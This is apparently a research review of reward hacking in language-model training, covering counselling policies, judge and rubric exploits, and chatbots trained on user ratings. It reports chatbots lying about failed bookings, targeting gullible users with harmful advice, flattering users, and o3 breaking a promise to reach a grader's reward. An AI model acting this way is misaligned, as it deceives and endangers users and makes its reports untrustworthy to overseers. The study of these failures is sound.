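The reward model learned from about 30,000 examples of clinical psychologists' preferences, using the Bradley–Terry formula. At each of 200 training steps, the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations, and each reply's score was compared with the average for its group of 16, as in SOTOPIA-RL. In total, the policy wrote 102,400 replies to 6,400 conversations, less than one pass through the data.

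The outside measure was MindEval, a benchmark that Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) designed with clinical psychologists. The model under test talks with a user simulator that plays a patient with a detailed life story. A judge model then rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five scales. Baldo and colleagues used 50 simulated patients, with the language model GLM 5.2 as both patient and judge.

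### Which parts of the counselling declined

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The table breaks the score down by scale, averaged over the late checkpoints. The last column is for a second policy, trained with a remedy called Dynalize.

| MindEval scale | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, steps 150–200 | Dynalize, steps 150–200 |
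|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Understanding the patient | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| **Overall** | **3.69** | **3.39** | **3.84** |

About half of the overall decline comes from the scale for AI-specific communication, which lowers the score for repeated phrases, shallow validation and replies that seem to follow a template. The model mostly became more formulaic, while its clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12.

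The best checkpoint has the highest of many noisy scores, so its score is partly due to luck. The true decline may therefore be a little smaller than the table shows.

The researchers ran the same experiment on short stories, with a public reward model trained on readers' preferences. The outside score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The model's habits also spread to the reasoning it writes before its answer, which the reward model doesn't score. The share of reasoning texts naming the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

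### Small habits that spread to most replies

The share of the counselling model's replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Its replies also grew longer, contained several questions, and often ended with two options for the patient.

In one of the published examples, a patient under stress says that all they can do is pray. The policy trained on the reward model alone opens with "Okay, I hear you", lists the patient's troubles back to them, and asks whether they want to talk about something else or keep going. The Dynalize policy asks what they pray for when they think about their grandfather. In another example, a patient gives a three-word answer to a question about their irritation, and the policy trained on the reward model alone replies with several paragraphs, bold type and a list of three exercises.

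Each of these habits can be fine in a single reply. "Okay" is an ordinary way to acknowledge what the patient said, and a choice of two topics can help a patient who is stuck. But if every reply opens the same way, the patient may stop believing that anyone is listening, and a patient who is always given two options only ever chooses between the counsellor's ideas. One psychologist who reviewed conversations for Pombal and colleagues thought most fostered dependency, because the model supplied all the solutions without first asking for the patient's own.

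How soon some habits do harm depends on the patient. In another comment, the reviewer thought the model had given a severely depressed patient with little energy more than they could handle by offering four options at once.

A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't take account of how common a habit has become. Suppose that opening with "Okay" adds 0.1 to a reply's score, and that a share *q* of replies open that way. The habit then adds 0.1*q* to the policy's average score, which is highest when every reply has it. Suppose its value to patients is instead

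$$0.1q - 0.2q^2$$

because each repetition makes the next one more tiresome. This value peaks when a quarter of replies open with "Okay", returns to zero at a half and is negative beyond that. Training still pushes towards 100%. Quality can therefore rise and then fall even if the reward model judges every individual reply correctly.

The training set-up also hid the repetition. The counsellor's earlier messages in each conversation came from the dataset, not the policy, so the reward model could not detect that the policy opened nearly every reply with the same word. In MindEval, the policy writes all of the counsellor's messages and the judge rates the whole conversation.

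### Training on up to four replies in a row

If that were the whole explanation, letting the policy continue its own conversations should help, because the repeated "Okay" would then appear in the text that the reward model reads. Baldo and colleagues tested this. Each run began with a conversation from the dataset. The policy replied, a language model playing the patient answered, and this continued for up to four policy replies. The reward model scored each reply given everything before it, and the average of the scores was the reward for the conversation:

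$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t, \qquad n \le 4$$

MindEval scores improved at first and then declined while the reward model's score kept rising, much as in the single-reply run. The counselling model showed some of the same habits, including stacking questions and asking questions with built-in options. It also showed habits suited to a longer conversation, such as retelling what the patient had said or ending with a stock question about whether there was anything else to discuss.

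Including the earlier replies in the reward model's input was evidently not enough to prevent repetition. The psychologists had compared replies within conversations written by other counsellors, so the reward model may have had few examples of a counsellor repeating the same phrases. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The run also doesn't show what would happen if each turn received separate credit. The reward model scored every turn, but training averaged those scores over the conversation, compared the average with those of the other conversations in its group, and applied the single difference to every word of the policy's replies. Suppose four replies score 2, 2, 2 and −0.4, and the group average is 1. The conversation averages 1.4, so training makes all four replies more likely, including the bad one. The Cambridge policies also learned from one number per conversation when they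 had only a success mark.

### A second model that writes penalties

Dynalize keeps the preference reward model and adds a list of penalties that changes during training. Every five steps, the program does the following:

1. It draws 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 conversations, and marks which ones scored above their group's average.
2. GLM 5.2 reads the replies and looks for a bad habit among the high-scoring ones. It has to find the habit in at least two conversations.
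3. It describes the habit in a sentence or two that can be checked against a single reply, such as asking two or more distinct questions in one turn.
4. Another pass discards the new penalty if an existing one already covers it.

This happens in the background, so training doesn't have to wait. A smaller judge model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new reply against the current list, and each penalty it finds costs half a point:

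$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

Here *h*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if reply *y* to conversation *x* shows habit *j*, and 0 otherwise. The program drops a penalty once no reply in a step triggers it.

Each penalty subtracts 0.5, so a reply that scores 1.8 but triggers three penalties ends up with 0.3 and loses to a plainer reply that scores 1.2 and triggers none. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a half-point gap corresponds to a 62% chance that a psychologist prefers the higher-scoring reply. To outscore a reply with no penalties, a reply with one penalty therefore needs an original score that implies more than a 62% chance of being preferred, and a reply with three needs one that implies more than about 82%.

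The program added 20 penalties in the counselling run, including one for stacked questions at step 37, one for openings such as "Okay" at step 47, and one for two-option endings at step 97. "Okay" spread just as it had without Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it. Some rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common persisted at a low rate.

With Dynalize, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The policy's reward from the reward model averaged 0.92 late in training, only slightly below the 1.00 it averaged without penalties. The remaining 0.12 decline in the MindEval score suggests that Dynalize greatly slows the exploitation but may not end it.

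By the end of training, the policy without penalties triggered more than four of the 20 descriptions per reply, and the Dynalize policy fewer than two. This comparison is biased towards Dynalize, because it was trained against the same descriptions and judge. The other policy's count is better evidence, because it almost tripled during training that did not use the descriptions.

In the multi-reply run, the reward penalized each kind of habit once per conversation, however many replies showed it. A policy that stacked questions in all four replies lost half a point, the same as one that did so in only one. MindEval scores nevertheless stayed high.

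Penalties of this kind can only target habits that have already appeared and are fairly common. If a habit occurs in 10% of replies, a sample of 32 will show it in at least two conversations about 84% of the time. If it occurs in 1% of replies, the figure is about 4%. A rare but serious mistake, such as missing a hint of suicidal thoughts, could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. MindEval wouldn't detect it either, because it excludes patients at imminent risk of harming themselves.

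### Retraining the reward model on the exploits

Baldo and colleagues also used the list of habits to try to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the replies generated during training, with both replies in a pair answering the same conversation. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and had scored in the top quarter, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model.

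The retrained reward model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When the researchers trained a fresh policy on it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell as the reward increased. Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the first set. One was for curt sign-offs such as "Night.", perhaps because many of the new pairs had trained the reward model to score long replies lower. But several others look like earlier ones, including those for stacked questions, questions with built-in answers, and restating the patient's words before asking anything. The retraining seems to have created new weaknesses and left some old ones in place.

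The unchanged accuracy shows that an ordinary test set reveals little about exploitation, because training moves the policy away from the kinds of reply in the set. The repair also had a weakness, because no psychologist judged the new pairs. A judge model identified the replies with bad habits and the old reward model selected the good ones from the rest, so any other fault that the old model rewarded could pass into the new one.

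One round of retraining is a limited test. Gao and colleagues calculated that repeated rounds keep adding to the gain, assuming each round uses fresh labels on the current policy's replies.

### How much the outside measure can show

People outside the project can't repeat the counselling experiment because the conversations and the reward model are private. The story-writing experiment used public data and showed the same pattern, so the result is less likely to depend on something peculiar to the private data. However, each task appears to have had only one training run of each kind.

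A larger concern is that language models did all the judging, and one of them, GLM 5.2, both wrote the penalties and scored the finished conversations. The researchers therefore had two other models rate the same conversations.

| Judge model | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, final | Dynalize, peak | Dynalize, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 4.13 | 4.06 |
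| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 | 4.13 | 4.06 |

All three show the decline and the advantage for Dynalize, so neither is a quirk of GLM 5.2.

But the judges may share a rule about length. MindEval has an optional instruction to lower all five ratings if more than a tenth of the counsellor's replies are longer than four sentences, and Baldo and colleagues used the version with length guidelines. The policy trained on the reward model alone wrote longer replies, so this rule could explain part of its decline on every scale. It could also explain part of Dynalize's lead, because many of the penalties target padding. Scoring the same conversations without the rule would show how much of each difference it explains.

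The rule is reasonable in itself, since a psychologist in Pombal and colleagues' study complained of having to reread long replies several times. Yet the reward model, which was also trained on psychologists' judgments, gave the long replies high scores. It may have learned their preferences incorrectly, or the psychologists may have liked such replies when they saw them one at a time. Psychologists would have to rate whole conversations with the trained policy to settle this, and Baldo and colleagues didn't ask them to.

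The evidence that MindEval matches human judgment is moderate. Four psychologists rated 60 conversations, and the judge's ranking correlated at 0.38 with the psychologists' average (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Pairs of psychologists agreed at between 0.12 and 0.39, so the judge did about as well as another psychologist would have. But that check used a different judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three general-purpose chatbots, so it doesn't establish how well the ratings match human judgment for a policy trained hard against a reward model.

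Human checks of this kind are feasible. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a model to conduct first interviews with psychiatric patients, using a judge model's rubric scores as the reward. Psychiatrists then played patients in 60 pairs of interviews, one with the trained model and one with the original. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, rated the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 pairs.

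The judge model's scores had also shown a large gain, so training on a model's scores can produce an improvement that experts recognise. The trained model also took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original. The extra turns could reflect thoroughness, since the biggest gains were in taking a medical history, but the rubric may also have rewarded asking more questions. The gain in fostering the relationship with the patient was the smallest of the 18 and the only one that was not statistically significant.

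A small panel of experts would not settle whether a model's counselling is good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies using a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable, and was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different but coherent views of good care, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Baldo and colleagues cite this study as a reason to prefer a learned reward to a written rubric. But if the psychologists who trained their reward model differed in the same way, its scores are a compromise that may not match any one psychologist's view.

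### Exploits of judge models

Researchers who use a judge model's scores as the reward run into similar exploits. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge, another copy of the same model, scored how closely each prediction matched the real reply in meaning and how much of the reply's information it included.

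The scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could reason before answering, but the log-probability that the model assigned to people's real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. Two people compared the models' replies with real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the original model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time, and never preferred a judge-trained model's reply.

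The trained models wrote long, over-accommodating replies, asked needless questions, repeated earlier messages word for word, and put several alternative replies in brackets. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward for suitable length, new ones appeared.

The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, which is encouraging. But nobody trained a policy against Opus 4.5, because it would have cost too much, and it might have weaknesses that a policy would find only by training on its scores. The researchers chose the small judge partly because its scores correlated above 0.5 with Opus 4.5's on 100 ordinary samples. Like the reward model's test accuracy, that correlation didn't predict how reliable the small judge would be once a policy was trained against it.

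### Exploits of written rubrics

When the reward comes from a rubric, a judge model marks whether a response meets each criterion, such as naming a warning sign in a medical answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then checked the judge's marks.

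At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly met according to the policy's judge that all three checking models rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, crediting something the answer only implied, and accepting a mention of the general topic. The mix of mistakes was similar for both judges, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

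A stronger judge did not fix the rubric. In the medical run that used one, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

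A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. As with Baldo's results, though, this is a disagreement between two sets of models, since no doctors compared the final answers.

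The same paper describes a way to decide when to stop training without consulting stronger judges. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers became without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the checking models' scores peaked, while the training judge's score gave no indication that training should stop.

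In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to identify when a policy begins to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faults in rubrics before training starts.

Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *Rubric Dropout*, instead remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. On science questions, quality peaked at about the same level with either method, then fell 22 points with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Late in training, the model trained on the full rubric filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists.

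Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised quality further. But dropping criteria can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, which was the main problem in Mahmoud's strong-judge run. Dynalize can add the missing criterion if the fault appears in the replies given to GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.2 identifies it as a fault.

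## Assistants trained on ratings from their users

Unlike the judge models in the last section, users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down have taken part in the conversation they are rating. A policy can therefore raise its reward either by helping the user or by using its replies to change what the user knows, feels or does before the rating. In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In all four settings, the chatbots learned to raise their ratings by changing what users knew, felt or did.

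Developers still have reasons to train on user ratings. Users provide them for free, a highly rated product is good for business, and the ratings can help a chatbot adapt to individual tastes. Paid annotators are harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about the particular person who will score its reply.

### Four settings and a training loop

| Setting | The simulated user | Turns | What earns a high rating |
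|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | 1 | Approval of the plan |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can read | 2 | Not mentioning an error |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication | 2 | Having done it, because the user then feels good |
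| Political questions | Asks for an opinion in language that reveals their own | 1 | Agreement |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Another copy of that model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini did the rating. Each round of training went as follows:

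1. The current policy holds a batch of conversations.
2. The program averages the user's ratings over the turns of each conversation.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. In a batch of 160, that is ten of each.
4. A method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

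This method suits user ratings because it needs only replies marked good or bad, while a preference reward model needs two replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, which a company would probably release.

### What the chatbots learned

The original model behaved well, apart from some of its action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. On the worst therapy topics, the share of harmful replies to susceptible users reached 100%. The problem also appeared in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so larger size did not prevent it.

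The revised version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) includes a conversation in which a user wants a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The reservation system is down, but the chatbot replies that it has booked the table, and the user rates the reply before finding out that it is false. Other chatbots in this setting talked the user out of booking, or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed. The chatbots' instructions included a statement that the user would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, which made it easier for the chatbots to discover lying as a strategy.

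In the therapy-talk setting, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction asks whether she could take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot praises the plan and suggests how to avoid detection. Some of this behaviour carried over to new settings, and a chatbot trained only on action advice also lied about bookings.

### How an early reply can buy a later rating

In one action-advice conversation, a transplant patient is thinking of skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The chatbot encourages the patient to take a break. The patient skips the dose and reports feeling wonderful, and the chatbot congratulates them. The simulation guaranteed that the patient would feel good, and the instructions for the rating model described the user as emotional and likely to rate replies by how they felt.

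Let *p* be the probability that the user does the harmful thing after the first reply, and *r*<sub>1</sub> the rating of that reply. The second reply gets *r*<sub>act</sub> if the user did it and *r*<sub>not</sub> otherwise. The conversation's expected reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r_1 + p\,r_{\text{act}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{not}}\big]$$

Suppose the second reply is rated 8 if the user acted and 5 if not. A careful first reply is rated 7 and leaves a 20% chance that the user acts, so the conversation averages 6.3. An encouraging first reply is rated 6.5 but raises the chance to 80%, so the conversation averages 6.95. Training favours the encouraging reply, although the user liked it less at the time and the second reply is no better in itself.

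This is ordinary credit assignment, but the early reply gets credit for steering the user. Rewarding each reply only with its own rating would remove the incentive to steer in this example, since 7 is higher than 6.5. It would not stop the false bookings, because they earn their rating immediately.

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns. Training became unstable, and harm did not increase much compared with one or two turns. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make long-run manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't test that.

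### Singling out 2% of users

To make the therapy conversations more realistic, the researchers divided the users into two groups. Susceptible users gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of temptations such as drinking, while the others gave high ratings for appropriate advice. The chatbot received notes on each user's history and character, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

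Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. The revised paper shows the chatbot's replies to two versions of a restaurant owner who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both versions send the same message, and only their character notes differ. The chatbot offers to help the independent version find the causes of his anger, but tells the gullible version to shout more often.

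The chatbot learned to target susceptible users faster when the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue than when the notes mentioned gullibility. It was worse at targeting them when both groups began with identical messages and only the user's next message could reveal their group. In that test, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with the others.

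Whether targeting pays depends on how good the cue is. Suppose approving a harmful plan raises a susceptible user's rating by 5 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. If *q* is the probability that this user is susceptible, approval pays when

$$5q > 6(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > 55\%$$

If half of all users are susceptible, a cue only has to be 1.2 times as common among them as among the others. If 2% are susceptible, it has to be about 59 times as common. The 2% result fits this calculation because the character notes were a nearly perfect cue. But half the users were susceptible in the tests with colours and identical openings, so those tests don't show that a weak cue would be enough when only 2% are.

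A post about the project, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, argues that the number of susceptible users probably matters more than their share, because a model needs only enough examples to learn the pattern. That is plausible when a clear cue identifies susceptible users. If the cue is weak, the share still matters, because when few users are susceptible, most of those the model takes for susceptible would give it a low rating.

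Targeting is also hard to detect from averages. If a policy's KL divergence from its reference is 10 nats with 2% of users and zero with the rest, the average is only 0.2 nats.

### What safety data and filters changed

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Harm fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the chatbot's scores on public tests improved, which could mislead a developer who relied on them. The table gives the scores from the revised paper, and lower is better in every column.

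| Training | Swayed by the user's opinion on quiz questions | Swayed by the user's opinion when giving feedback | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
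| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The booking chatbot, which lied to its users, scored the same on the tests as the original model. The therapy chatbot trained with safety data looked better than the original, although it still encouraged harmful plans. None of the test prompts described a gullible user or a failed booking, so they did not trigger the behavior the chatbots had learned.

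The second remedy was to filter the conversations before training, using GPT-4o-mini to remove those it classified as harmful. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one with a long list of principles and one that used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. The ratings of the remaining conversations may explain why. Suppose replies range from 0, which firmly discourages a plan, to 10, which strongly encourages it, and the filter removes everything above 4. Susceptible users still rate the 4s highest and the 0s lowest, so training pushes the chatbot towards more encouragement, and it may continue past 4. If this is right, checking that every training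 example is harmless isn't enough to prevent harmful replies, because users can still give higher ratings to the slightly more harmful of two acceptable replies.

In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking. When a user wanted a film festival pass and the tool failed, the chatbot warned that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter model missed this subtler behaviour even though it could read the tool's error message and its instructions described hiding such errors as deception. Carroll, in a talk titled *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares this to whack-a-mole, since removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive in place. Users who are talked out of a booking may never find out that they were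 misled, whereas those told of a false restaurant booking find out when they arrive.

### How much simulated users can show

The main objection is that the researchers wrote the incentive themselves. In the overspending topic, for example, they told the rating model that a susceptible user would like the chatbot to approve of the spending. The booking tool always failed, and in the action advice topic, users always felt good after harmful acts. The experiments therefore show that further training can lead a safety-trained model to find an exploit when one exists, but they can't show how often real people reward such behaviour.

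Williams and colleagues reply that the feedback has to be realistic for only a small minority of users, because the chatbot learned to target 2% of them. They add that everyone shares some weaknesses, since nobody can check a hidden tool call. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real annotators in lower-stakes tasks.

The reply is convincing about the lies about bookings, which exploit missing information rather than an unusual personality. It is weaker for therapy talk, where it depends on vulnerable people rating responses consistently and on the model being able to identify them. Real users rate few responses, for many reasons. The 2025 version of the paper is also more cautious, and says that measuring how often this happens would require experiments in real use.

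The evidence from real users in earlier sections shows milder problems. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye too often, which is irritating but much less serious than approving of theft. But that study did not test whether the chatbot treated a small group of users differently, and an average over all users could hide such a difference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

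In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

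A small change in reward weights can reverse what a policy learns. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the main reward and gains 3 on the ratings reward. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings reward 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.2. At 0.7 and 0.3, it raises the total by 0.2, so training favours it.

OpenAI tested the update before release, and most results looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage, which overlap with what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. A good result could therefore mean that the model was more helpful or that it was more flattering. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, which was the best warning OpenAI received.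 It released the model anyway because of users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. These changes are more about detecting problems than about changing the reward.

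OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the reward. This should help with praise that users later regret, or a booking that turns out not to exist. But the action-advice experiment shows that rewarding later reactions can also reward changing the user. A user whom the chatbot has gradually made dependent may report being very satisfied.

The episode is the clearest real-world counterpart to Williams' experiments, but the published evidence doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the ratings reward. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The character notes played a similar role in Williams' therapy setting by letting the chatbot adapt its replies to the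 person.

### Learning habits or learning to please the grader

A chatbot that flatters may have learned a specific habit, like the counselling model that opened most replies with "Okay", or it may have learned a more general policy of working out what earns a good score and producing that. The two look the same during training, but if the source of the score changed, the habit would persist, while the general policy would adapt to whatever it predicted the new grader would reward.

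The chatbots' written reasoning is poor evidence on this. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy chatbot to reason before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely wrote about exploiting anyone. In one test, the notes included a claim that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill this user, but the chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies. The chatbot had not been trained with written reasoning, so its justifications may have little to do with what produced the advice.

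Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, test for the general kind by changing what a model believes about its grader. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain feature *f*, while the developer *D* wants the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

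$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

*G*<sub>f</sub> means that the grader rewards the feature, and *D*<sub>¬f</sub> means that the developer wants the opposite. The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the developer. Setting the grader against the developer matters because articles about a feature might make a model use it more, regardless of who they say likes it.

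*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish without the tool. The table gives the results from the full paper.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
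|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty earned reward, so it would have scored better on a test that made this belief likely.

On harmless questions of coding style, the gap also tended to grow over training, although the trend varied between tests. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a separate model that another group had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap rose from 33 points before that training to 86 points after it.

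These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but they come from coding and office-style tasks and from an unreleased version of an older model. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might rely on simple habits for pleasing users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. More recent models also show awareness of graders. Anthropic, for example, detected it in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like the pursuit of good scores.

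Other researchers have tried to predict which tendencies training will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose a round of training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor *w*, which is larger for better-rewarded replies, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If *z* is 1 for replies with some trait and 0 for the rest, the share of replies with the trait changes by

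$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathbb{E}[wz]}{\bar w} - \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

The formula includes only the correlation between the trait and the reward, so the trait can spread whether or not it caused the reward. If 20% of replies flatter the user and their factor is 1.1 while the others' is 1, the share of flattering replies rises to 21.6% after one round and 63% after twenty. This happens even if the flattering replies earned more only because they were also more helpful, as long as flattery and helpfulness keep occurring together. In the paper's toy experiment, traits spread or declined as the formula predicted, and a trait that no reply showed could not spread.

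The same reasoning suggests that a general strategy can become more common than a task-specific habit when training is spread over many tasks. Suppose that in every training task, a habit specific to that task starts out 100 times as common as the strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each round of practice multiplies the weight of both by 1.1. After 60 rounds on one task, the habit is still 100 times as common. If the 60 rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit gets six rounds of practice while the general strategy gets all 60, and the strategy ends up 1.7 times as common as each habit.

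*Physics of RL* proposes this effect based on a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts very rare. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) also predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Large numbers of users with different tastes might provide this kind of variety. Flattery works on some users and bluntness on others, but a chatbot that works out what each person will rate highly could succeed with nearly all of them. Williams' therapy chatbot treated two kinds of user differently, but it could have done so by following a simple rule based on the character notes. Højmark's method could help to show whether the chatbot had learned such a rule or had learned to work out what each user would rate highly. Researchers would give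 copies of the chatbot opposite beliefs about what gullible users reward and check whether their advice changes.

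## Agents rewarded for how the conversation ends

The booking chatbots in the last section earned high ratings for reservations that did not exist, because users rated the reply before finding out. A program that looked for the reservation in the restaurant's database would have given those replies no reward. Where a program can check the result like this, developers have good reason to drop the learned per-turn score and reward only the result.

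### A service agent that earns 1 or 0

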